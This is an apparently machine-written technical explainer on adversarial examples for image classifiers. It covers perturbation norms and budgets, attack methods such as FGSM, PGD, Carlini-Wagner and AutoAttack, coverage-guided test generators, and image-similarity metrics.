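# Perturbation size, visual similarity and label diversity in adversarial examples

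## Adversarial examples as test inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Much of the research concerns photographs and image classifiers, and the alteration is often so slight that a person comparing the two pictures sees no difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They slightly changed the pixel values of photographs that the classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly, and printed a column of the results, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that a classifier mislabelled it, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the subject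 with a panda.

Testers also make adversarial images, to find where a model fails before anyone relies on it. They have to decide how much they may alter an image. A higher limit makes failures easier to find, but the altered image may stop looking like the original, and if it changes enough, an answer counted as an error may be correct for the new image.

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to labels. A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so a 32×32 colour image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier turns that list into one score per label and returns the label with the highest score. Three collections of labelled images recur in this field: MNIST (28×28 grey images of handwritten digits, ten labels), CIFAR-10 (32×32 colour images, ten labels) and ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 labels). *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*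 (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses all three. A classifier has no built-in way to decline an unsuitable picture, so a classifier of animals will return the name of an animal even when given a photograph of a car.

The tester starts with a seed image x that the model classifies correctly and adds a perturbation δ, which is a change to each pixel value. The altered image is x′ = x + δ. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses the software-testing terms "test case" for one such input and "test suite" for a set of them. One seed can produce several test cases, since different attacks, or the same attack with different settings, usually produce different images.

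### The size of a change

A norm condenses the thousands of entries of δ into one number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all n pixel values:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

If an attack raises one value by 0.03, lowers another by 0.04 and leaves the rest unchanged, the perturbation has an L∞ size of 0.04 and an L2 size of 0.05.

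The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size that an attack may use, though the actual change can be smaller. An L∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. An L2 budget limits the combined change across all pixel values, so an attack can concentrate it on a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a study that uses attacks to compare computer models of the visual brain, states that L2 attacks can appear to concentrate their noise on the salient parts of a picture, while L∞ attacks spread small adjustments over the whole picture.

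Budgets come in two notations. Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers usually work with those numbers divided by 255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each value move by eight steps, or about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, and a budget of 0.1 is 25.5/255. (A file cannot hold half a step, so a saved image that stays within 0.1 differs from its seed by at most 25 steps per value.)

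Values of ε in older papers may not be on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that the panda's ε of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step after GoogLeNet, the classifier they attacked, converts pixel values to its own range. On the 0-to-1 scale, where one step is 0.0039, 0.007 would be nearly two steps. The same paper also reports a result for ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 images after preprocessing that left the values with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Converting that 0.1 to steps on the 0-to-255 scale requires knowing what the preprocessing did.

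The two norms obey the inequality ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞, with equality when every value moves by the same amount. Because n grows with resolution, one L∞ budget permits very different L2 sizes:

| Image | Pixel values (n) | Largest L2 size at L∞ budget 8/255 | Largest L2 size at L∞ budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 grey | 784 | 0.88 | 2.8 |
| 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 12.2 | 38.8 |

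Changes with nearly the same L2 size can also be distributed differently across an image. In a 32×32 colour image, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74. Turning only one black pixel white gives √3, or 1.73. The L∞ sizes of these two changes are 0.031 and 1.

Resolution matters just as much for L2 budgets, and an L2 figure means little without the image size. A budget of 2 allows a typical change (the root mean square over all values) of about 9/255 in a 32×32 colour image, but only about 1.3/255 in a 224×224 one. Several papers correct for this. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) sets the L2 budget at 2 for images 224 pixels wide and scales it in proportion to the width. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues divide the squared L2 size by n, which gives the mean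 squared error. Szegedy and colleagues had already reported the square root of that quantity, and their average for 64 altered AlexNet images was 0.0065, or about 1.7 steps out of 255.

Neither norm measures how similar two pictures look to a person. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) gives the example of shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, which people barely notice but which is a large perturbation for most images in any norm of this family. Testers therefore also use similarity metrics that compare the two pictures by their structure or by the features that a neural network extracts from them.

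### How the tester knows the right answer

A test needs an expected result. For ordinary software, the specification supplies it, but a newly generated image has no predefined correct label. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. People could label every altered image, but this would take time and money. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) describes the usual approach, which is to start from seed images with known labels, apply small perturbations, and assume that the labels stay the same.

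The definitions of failure that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set side by side show how much depends on this assumption. Let f be the classifier and c the true label. An altered image x′ could count as a failure because the model's answer has changed, f(x′) ≠ f(x); because the answer is wrong for the altered image, f(x′) ≠ c(x′); or because it differs from the seed's true label, f(x′) ≠ c(x). Testers care about f(x′) ≠ c(x′) but can compute only the other two, since c(x′) is unknown. All three conditions are equivalent if the model classified the seed correctly and the perturbation did not change the true label. Testers can choose correctly classified seeds, but they have to assume that the label is unchanged. When that assumption is wrong, the test can count a correct answer as an error.

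For very small budgets, the assumption that a perturbed image keeps its seed's label is hard to dispute. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently when every value differs by less than that. Above 1/255, the assumption depends on human judgement and becomes weaker as the budget grows. It fails at an L∞ budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, because every pixel value can then reach 0.5 and the attack can turn any seed into a uniform grey rectangle. Budgets used in practice lie between these extremes, and the right limit depends on the images. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and Goodfellow and colleagues considered ε = 0.25 fair for them because people can easily read digits with that much noise, but this does not show that 0.25 is fair for photographs.

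The choice of norm affects how much an image can be perturbed before it is unsafe to assume that its label still applies. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compared distances between MNIST digits, leaving out the 1s. In L2, the closest two digits with different labels were a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. Random noise of up to 0.3 per value, added to a 4, had an L2 size of 4.8 and left the digit a 4. An L2 limit large enough to allow this noise would therefore also allow some 4s to be changed into 9s. In L∞, the closest pair with different labels was 0.76 apart, well above the noise limit of 0.3. This is an argument for using L∞ on images of ink on blank paper, where changing one digit into another requires some pixels to change almost completely between ink and blank. The argument is weaker for photographs, where one object can be changed into another without such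 extreme changes in pixel values.

Goodfellow also argues that ε should be as large as it can be while the label still holds, rather than small enough that nobody notices the change, as is commonly assumed. The aim is to test the model on as many inputs as possible. On this view, an altered image can look visibly noisy and still be valid, meaning that people would still give it the seed's label.

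### Two purposes of testing

People who make adversarial examples want different things from them, and a sensible budget for one purpose may be a poor one for another.

A security evaluation tests whether an attacker within a stated limit can succeed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) requires a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The perturbation limit ε is one of the capabilities, and it applies to both attacker and defender. If the makers of a defence claim that it withstands L2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an adversarial example of size 3 may be informative but does not refute the claim. One success per seed is enough, and it doesn't matter which wrong label the model gives unless the attacker wants a particular one.

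A software test looks for many different failures on plausible inputs. A thousand altered images that all fail in the same way are much less useful to a developer than a hundred that fail in different ways. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) contrasts attacks, which optimise misclassification under a norm limit, with testing methods, which aim at the number and diversity of failures, the quality of the test cases and the coverage of the model's internal behaviour. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also describes testing as balancing fault exposure, variety in the model's behaviour and closeness to the seed. In both papers, a fixed "budget" means the amount of testing allowed, not ε.

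Riccio and Tonella think pixel noise is more relevant to security than to software testing, since cameras in the field hardly produce such patterns unless they malfunction. Carlini and colleagues still see a use for it in testing, because an attack searches for rare faults that random trials would probably miss. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. If a determined attack finds nothing, random disturbances probably won't either. This seems right, but only for disturbances of the kind the attack could have made. A model that withstands every perturbation of 8/255 may still fail in fog. Adversarial examples are therefore good evidence of a model's stability around its seeds but rather weak evidence of how often it will fail in use.

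### Which errors count, and how often they occur

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. In the notation of *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026), it searches for a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the correct label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs one chosen wrong label t, so that f(x + δ) = t. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the same distinction in its terminology. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but the reverse does not hold. Each seed has nine possible targets when there are ten labels and 999 with ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so a targeted result means little unless the tester explains how the targets were chosen. The type of attack also affects how label diversity should be interpreted, because the spread of wrong labels always reflects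 the model and the attack, but in a targeted attack it also reflects the tester's list of targets.

The attack success rate is the share of altered images that the model mislabels or, for a targeted attack, the share that receive the chosen label. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) divides successes by all the altered images, while Jung and Szyller count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The two rates are equal if the model classified every original image correctly, and otherwise they can differ. Suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 images, and an untargeted attack makes it mislabel 450 of those 900. The success rate is 50% if the tester altered only those 900. If the tester also altered the other 100 and the model still mislabelled them all, the rate over all 1,000 images would be 55%. Robust accuracy, the share of the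 full set that the model still labels correctly under attack, is 45%.

All these figures depend on the attack as well as the model. When an attack fails, a better search might still have found an adversarial example within the same budget, and Carlini and colleagues note that determining this exactly is usually computationally infeasible. Robust accuracy is also an average, so, as Jung and Szyller observe, a value of 90% at 4/255 does not identify the images that are easiest to attack.

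A tester who sets ε limits perturbation size but cares about how closely the altered images resemble their seeds and how many different wrong labels they produce. The definitions alone do not determine how these three quantities change as ε increases. Perturbation size may rise with ε or stop short of it, depending on the attack. Similarity should fall as the perturbations grow, but the norms do not determine how fast it falls or when people begin to notice the changes. Label diversity could rise, because a larger ε puts more wrong labels within reach of each seed, or fall, because an attack that pushes harder in one direction may drive many seeds to the same few labels.

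## How attack methods control the size of the perturbation

An attack can limit perturbation size to ε, penalize size while searching for a successful perturbation, or produce the size as a by-product of searching for something else. This choice determines whether ε describes the finished images. With a limit, most perturbations end up at or near ε. With a penalty, the size varies by seed, and the tester may not set an ε at all. When size is a by-product, the tester has to measure the finished images to learn it.

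### One step of size ε

Training adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network gives the correct label y of an image x a low probability. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to increase the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓJ, has one entry per pixel value. Slightly raising a pixel value increases the loss if its entry is positive, and slightly lowering it increases the loss if the entry is negative.

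The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses only the signs of these entries:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method moves every value with a nonzero gradient up or down by exactly ε in a single step. It then clips any value outside the permitted range, so a black pixel cannot become darker. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes this clipping explicitly. If no value is clipped and no gradient is zero, the perturbation has an L∞ size of ε and an L2 size of ε√n, where n is the number of values. This is the largest L2 size possible under an L∞ limit of ε.

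Goodfellow and colleagues derived the method from a linear model, which scores an image by multiplying each pixel value by a weight wᵢ and adding the results. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by the sum of wᵢδᵢ. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in magnitude, the score rises most when every δᵢ has magnitude ε and the same sign as its weight. The rise is then εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of pixel values. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the rise is about 1 for a 32×32 colour image and about 47 for a 224×224 one. Random noise of the same L∞ size has an expected effect of zero, because its signs are unrelated to the weights.

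For logistic regression, a linear model with two labels, the single FGSM step is the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Neural networks are only approximately linear, so one step may miss errors that exist within the budget. A tester can try FGSM at several values of ε and keep the smallest that works. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that the result may still not be the least visible change, because the search covers only one direction.

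### Repeated steps with a projection

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it as a general test of robustness and described FGSM as a one-step version of the same idea. With a step size α, the update is

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵏ, y)) )

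When an image leaves the ε-ball, which is the set of all images within ε of the seed, the projection Π replaces it with the nearest image in the ball. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping each value to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. For an L2 budget, the projection shrinks every entry of the perturbation by the same factor. If the budget is 0.5 and the perturbation has grown to 0.6, every entry shrinks to five sixths of its value.

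Suppose that one pixel value starts at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, the budget is 4/255 and the step size is 2/255. The value may then move between 96 and 104. If the gradient stays positive, three steps go as follows:

| Step | Value before | Sign of gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | + | 102 | 102 |
| 2 | 102 | + | 104 | 104 |
| 3 | 104 | + | 106 | 104 |

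The projection has no effect until the third step, when it returns the value from 106 to 104. Further steps in the same direction would leave it at 104. If the gradient had turned negative before the third step, the value would have gone back to 102 and ended with half the permitted change. A value that started at 254 could rise by only 1, because 255 is the maximum.

PGD often begins at a random point in the ε-ball instead of at the seed, and testers may run it several times from different points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The final losses were very similar, but pairs of perturbations were about as far apart as two random points in the ball and nearly at right angles to each other. One seed can therefore yield many distinct test images at the same ε.

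The number and size of an attack's steps determine how much of the perturbation ball it can reach. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255 to make CIFAR-10 images for training. Ten such steps can move a pixel value by 20/255, enough to cross the whole allowed range of 16/255. Most of the paper's evaluations used 40 steps.

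### Why these attacks use up the budget

Neither FGSM nor PGD has a term in its objective that rewards a smaller change. In a linear model the loss keeps rising up to the edge of the ball, so the best perturbation puts every pixel value at its limit. Networks are close enough to linear over short distances that many values behave in the same way. A standard PGD run also continues after the label has changed, since a more confident error has a higher loss. (Some programs stop at the first wrong label, and their images can be smaller.)

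The L∞ size of a PGD perturbation is usually ε, because only one value has to change by ε for the L∞ size to reach it. The L2 size can vary more, so two attacks with the same ε can produce images that differ from their seeds by different amounts. For a 32×32 colour image with an ε of 4/255, the L2 size is 0.87 if all 3,072 values change by 4/255. If half of them change by 4/255 and the other half by only 2/255, the L2 size is 0.69, although the L∞ size is the same.

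With a budget of 8/255, an attack that uses the full budget changes a seed by about 8/255 even if a change of 1/255 would make the model mislabel it. The altered image is less like the original than it needed to be, and the size of the change does not show how easily the model fails on that seed.

A numerical fault can also leave PGD's perturbation well below the limit. When a model is almost certain of the correct label, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is nearly zero, and a computer may round it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the pixel value does not change. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a CIFAR-10 model that had almost no nonzero gradient entries. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant restored the gradients without changing any of its labels, and gave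 a much more accurate estimate of robustness. When PGD images hardly differ from their starting points, testers should suspect this fault before concluding that the model is robust.

### Size as a cost

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) builds test suites with PGD and with an attack that penalises perturbation size. PGD maximises a loss subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation. The other attack minimises a weighted sum of ‖δ‖ and a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to success. PGD requires a choice of ε, for which the paper uses 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while the other attack requires a choice of weight instead.

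This second attack comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They wanted the smallest change that makes the model output a chosen label t. The condition "the model outputs t" is either true or false, so it gives a gradient method no direction to follow. They replaced it with a function f that decreases as t gains on the other labels, and minimised

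‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for label i, the model's raw score before it converts scores into probabilities. The constant c is the weight on success, and κ (kappa) is the confidence setting.

If the target label scores 4 and the highest-scoring other label scores 7, f is 3, and raising the target's score reduces the total. When the two scores are equal, f is 0. If κ is 0, f cannot fall any further, so only a smaller δ can reduce the total. The search therefore settles near the decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from one label to another. If κ is 5, f keeps falling until the target leads by 5, so the search continues past the boundary.

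*Choosing c.* If c is too small, leaving the image unchanged gives a lower loss than changing it, and the attack fails. If c is too large, the search moves too greedily towards the wrong label and changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes. They therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the smallest that any c gave, and in 98% it was within 30%. These experiments used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image, whereas FGSM takes one step.

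Attacks that use a weighted sum do not all put the weight c on the same term. Szegedy and colleagues put it on the distance in 2013, so a larger c meant a smaller change. Anyone comparing settings between programs has to check which term each one weights.

Raising κ produces more confident errors but requires larger changes to the image. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the straight line from the seed to the adversarial image, which allows a rough estimate of the increase. Suppose that the correct label's logit is 10 higher than the target's at the seed, and that the two are equal at an L2 distance of 1. If the trend continued, reaching κ = 5, where the target's logit is 5 higher, would require a distance of about 1.5.

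The extra confidence matters when the tester wants an image made for one model to fool another. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. As κ increased from 0 to 20, the share of images that also fooled the other model rose steadily to nearly 100%. The review *Adversarial Examples* (2018) also associates high-confidence attacks with large perturbations and high transfer rates.

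Values of κ are not comparable across models because κ is measured in the units of the logits. For example, Carlini and Wagner studied defensive distillation, a training method that makes logits much larger. They found that the average sum of the logits' magnitudes was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one, so a lead of 20 would be very large in the ordinary network but may be small in the distilled one.

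*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a widely used software library, writes the same loss differently. It adds κ to the difference of logits and replaces negative results with 0. This version is always exactly κ larger than the original, so both have their minimum at the same image. The manual also gives an untargeted form.

The final size of a perturbation also depends on how the attack keeps pixel values in range and rounds them. Carlini and Wagner keep each value between 0 and 1 by writing it as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w, which can take any value. They then round the result to multiples of 1/255, the values an image file can hold. Rounding hardly affects FGSM at ε = 0.1, but it can undo an attack whose changes are smaller than 1/255. When that happens, they change one pixel value at a time until the attack works again.

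The L∞ version needs a different penalty because the gradient of the L∞ norm ignores every change except the largest, so the search can alternate between reducing the changes to two pixels without making progress on both. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ, which starts at 1 and falls by 10% each time the search gets all changes below it. About 41 reductions bring it to 0.013, the average size they report for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10.

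### Minimum-norm attacks

With κ at 0, the Carlini-Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack. Such attacks search for the smallest δ, in a chosen norm, that makes the model's answer wrong while keeping every pixel value in range. The size of the δ they find estimates the seed's distance from the nearest decision boundary.

For a linear classifier, the L2 distance from an input to the boundary between the correct label and label k is exactly g/‖v‖₂, where g is the correct label's score minus label k's score and v is the difference between their weight vectors. DeepFool, an early minimum-norm attack, treats the network as linear around the current input, steps towards the nearest boundary under that approximation, and repeats from the new point until the label changes.

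No practical method guarantees the true minimum for a network, and different methods can give very different answers. On the same ImageNet classifier, Carlini and Wagner measured an average L2 size of 0.91 for DeepFool and 0.32 for their own untargeted attack. The smaller figure is equivalent to changing about 6,700 of the image's 268,203 pixel values by one step each. Their L∞ comparison for targeted attacks also includes FGSM and the iterative gradient sign method, a forerunner of PGD. Both normally treat size as a limit, so Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε at which each one succeeded:

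| Attack | MNIST: mean L∞ size (success rate) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, smallest working ε | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| Iterative gradient sign, smallest working ε | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.010 (99%) |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |

The mean perturbation sizes cover only successful attacks, so FGSM's means describe the easier cases. On ImageNet, its single step reached the target label, one of 1,000, in only 2% of attempts, even with a free choice of ε. On CIFAR-10, the iterative method's perturbations are close in size to those of Carlini-Wagner, which suggests that taking repeated steps matters more there than whether the attack caps the size or includes it in the objective it minimizes.

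The choice of target label also affects the size of the perturbation. On ImageNet, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack produced perturbations with an average L2 norm of 0.32 when any wrong label was acceptable, 0.96 for an average target and 2.22 for the label with the lowest predicted probability.

Newer minimum-norm attacks combine the two approaches by running a PGD-like search with a size limit that changes during the run. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) describe one called APGDmin in *Adversarial Frontiers*. It first estimates the distance to the boundary from the gradient. For an L∞ attack, moving every pixel value by r changes the score difference by roughly r times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If the correct label leads by 4 and that sum is 400, the first estimate of r is 0.01. The attack then shrinks the limit towards the smallest successful size so far whenever a step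 produces a wrong label, and enlarges it whenever a step fails. It keeps the best image it has found, and one run replaces a series of PGD runs at different limits.

The perturbation sizes these attacks find are upper limits on the true minimum distance, because a better search might find a smaller perturbation. The sizes can also be used to work out the attack's result at any budget ε. A seed with a successful change of 3/255 counts as a failure at every ε from 3/255 upwards, so these attacks are an efficient way to draw a robustness curve.

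Images from minimum-norm attacks can be fragile because they lie so close to the boundary. Croce and Hein left FAB, one such attack, out of their tests of classifiers with a random component, where a small variation in the classifier would probably have restored the correct label. The same weakness could affect a test suite that a developer reuses after retraining a model. PGD images usually lie further past the boundary, so they should be less sensitive to such variation, but they differ more from their seeds.

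### AutoAttack and current practice

Results from PGD depend on the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and poor choices can make a weak model look robust. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove these choices. The tester supplies the model, the images, the norm and ε, and the program runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size.
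- APGD with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. It aims in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- FAB, the minimum-norm attack mentioned above, with the same number of targets.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries to the model per image.

APGD starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the ball. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps increased the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving the step, it resumes from the best image so far. With 100 steps, the first three checkpoints come after steps 22, 41 and 57.

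The second loss divides the correct label's lead by the gap between the highest logit and a lower one. Multiplying all the logits by 100 therefore doesn't change the loss, which avoids the vanishing gradients described earlier. On the CIFAR-10 model with almost no usable gradients, APGD reduced robust accuracy to 79.67% with cross-entropy and to 41.16% with the new loss.

AutoAttack counts a seed as a failure if any of its four attacks succeeds within ε. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and by more than ten percentage points for 13. This makes it a good test of whether errors exist within ε. It is less suitable for producing images with perturbations of a controlled size, because three of its attacks treat ε as a limit while FAB minimises the change.

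AutoAttack is still the standard in 2026. Scionis and colleagues describe it as the basis of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, and list its usual budgets as 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ and 3 in L2 for ImageNet. Many researchers use PGD for routine measurements because it needs less compute. Bartoldson and colleagues used AutoAttack for their main results, and note that the accuracy they measured with 40-step PGD tends to be about one percentage point higher.

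Scionis and colleagues propose replacing the single budget with groups of minimum-norm attacks. They chose the groups on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. They scored each method by how close its results over all budgets came to the best results from their whole pool of attacks. With 12,000 passes through the model per image, the new groups matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models in L2 and on 10 in L∞. This score may favour the new groups somewhat, because they come from the same pool of attacks that sets the standard. To compare AutoAttack over a range of budgets, they had to run it at ten values of ε for each model and interpolate between the results.

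### Coverage-guided mutation: DeepHunter

Software-testing tools often optimize for other measures, such as the commonly used neuron coverage, rather than the greatest loss or the smallest change. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's internal units that at least one test image activates above a threshold. The idea comes from code coverage, which measures how much of a program its tests execute.

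Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, adapted fuzzing, a method of testing software with large numbers of randomly altered inputs. DeepHunter repeats the following loop:

1. It picks a batch of images from a pool, with priority for batches that it has seldom used, and samples some images from the batch.
2. It alters each sampled image at random several times and discards results that break a validity rule.
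3. It saves every altered image that the model mislabels.
4. It runs the remaining altered images through the model and measures coverage. If they activate something new, they join the pool as a batch for further alteration.

The random alterations are of two kinds. Four change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four move the picture (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation). An image may undergo only one movement in its whole history, because several in a row are more likely to make it meaningless. Changes to pixel values can accumulate, and DeepHunter limits them with this rule:

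- if fewer than α × (number of pixels) have changed, each may change by any amount;
- otherwise, no pixel may change by β × 255 or more.

The constants α and β lie between 0 and 1. For example, if α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, up to 15 pixels of a 28×28 digit could turn from black to white, with an L∞ size of 1 and an L2 size of up to 3.9. Alternatively, all 784 pixels could change by up to 50 steps, with an L∞ size of 0.2 and an L2 size of up to 5.5.

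DeepHunter thus limits only part of the difference from the seed. If the image has moved, the rule compares it with the moved version of the seed. This makes sense for judging whether the picture is still recognisable, but even a slight shift counts as a large perturbation, so the L∞ or L2 distance from the original may be far above what α and β suggest. However, the rule never compares an image with its previous altered version, so small changes to pixel values cannot add up beyond the limit over many rounds.

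The loop does not select small changes over large ones, as long as both follow these rules. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a conflict between revealing errors and keeping the images meaningful.

Later tools also aimed to increase coverage but used different search methods. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes DeepSmartFuzzer, which uses a tree search to find promising sequences of alterations, and DeepEvolution, which evolves a population of them. Harel-Canada and colleagues instead added a coverage term to PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, so perturbation size was controlled in the same way as in the original attacks.

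### A trained generator: AdvGAN

The attacks described so far run a new search or calculation for every seed. AdvGAN trains a second neural network, the generator, to produce perturbations directly. It builds on generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make realistic data while another network, the discriminator, learns to tell the generator's output from real examples.

AdvGAN's generator outputs a perturbation that the program adds to the seed. According to Mzoughi and colleagues, training aims for an altered image that looks real, stays visually similar to the seed, and is mislabeled by the classifier under test. After training, creating a new test image takes one pass through the generator, with no further search.

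The generator is therefore penalized for dissimilarity during training, and the size of each perturbation depends on what it has learned. A penalty that works on average over the training images does not guarantee that the perturbation of any particular image stays below a given ε. Changing the balance between realism, success and similarity means training the generator again, whereas a PGD user only has to change ε.

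### Search in a latent space: SINVAD

In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) describe SINVAD, which searches for images using a variational autoencoder instead of adding a perturbation to pixels. A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks trained on ordinary images. The encoder E turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, its latent vector, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. For MNIST, Kang and colleagues mostly used vectors of 400 numbers for images of 784 pixels. Most random settings of 784 pixels look like static, but the decoder has learned to produce digits, so a search among latent vectors mostly yields images that look like digits.

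To find an image that the model labels differently from the seed x, SINVAD uses a genetic algorithm. It encodes the seed and adds random noise to the vector to create a population of candidates. It decodes each one, shows the image to the classifier and assigns a score, where lower is better:

- infinity, if the label is the same as the seed's;
- |E(x′) − E(x)|, the distance between the two latent vectors, if the label is different.

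The algorithm keeps the candidates with the lowest scores. It combines parts of their vectors, adds a little noise, and resets some entries to the seed's original values to remove unnecessary changes. It then repeats the process with the new population.

SINVAD resembles a minimum-norm attack, except that it measures distance in the latent space. A small latent change can move or bend a stroke of a digit, which alters many pixels by large amounts. SINVAD can therefore produce an image that looks like a natural variant of the seed but differs from it by far more in L∞ distance than PGD would be allowed. Kang and colleagues also want these images to be ambiguous between two labels for people as well as for the model, so the seed's label may no longer be clearly correct for some of them.

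Some of the pixel difference arises before the search begins, because an autoencoder rarely reproduces its input exactly. To see how much the search itself changed, a tester can compare the result with the image obtained by encoding and decoding the seed with no other change, as well as with the seed.

DeepHunter, AdvGAN and SINVAD can work under a strict pixel budget if the tester measures each finished image and discards those above the limit. This may remove most of SINVAD's output, and a count of failures should include only the images that remain. Clipping the changes to fit the budget would keep every image, but the tester would have to run the model on the clipped images, since they may no longer cause errors.

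## Measuring how closely an altered image resembles the original

PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and CLIP similarity compare an altered image with its seed. Testers use FID and the Inception Score to judge whether a whole set of altered images looks like real photographs. Neither kind of metric can replace the other. If a generator replaced each seed with a flawless photograph of something else, the set would look realistic, but no image would resemble its seed and the seeds' labels would be wrong for the new images.

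| Metric | What it compares | Best value | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | altered image and seed | infinite | higher is more alike |
| SSIM | altered image and seed | 1 | higher is more alike |
| LPIPS | altered image and seed | 0 | lower is more alike |
| CLIP similarity | altered image and seed | 1 | higher is more alike |
| FID | set of altered images and set of real ones | 0 | lower is more alike |
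| Inception Score | nothing; it uses the altered set alone | number of labels | higher counts as better |

### PSNR

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the mean squared error, MSE = ‖δ‖₂² / n, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE)

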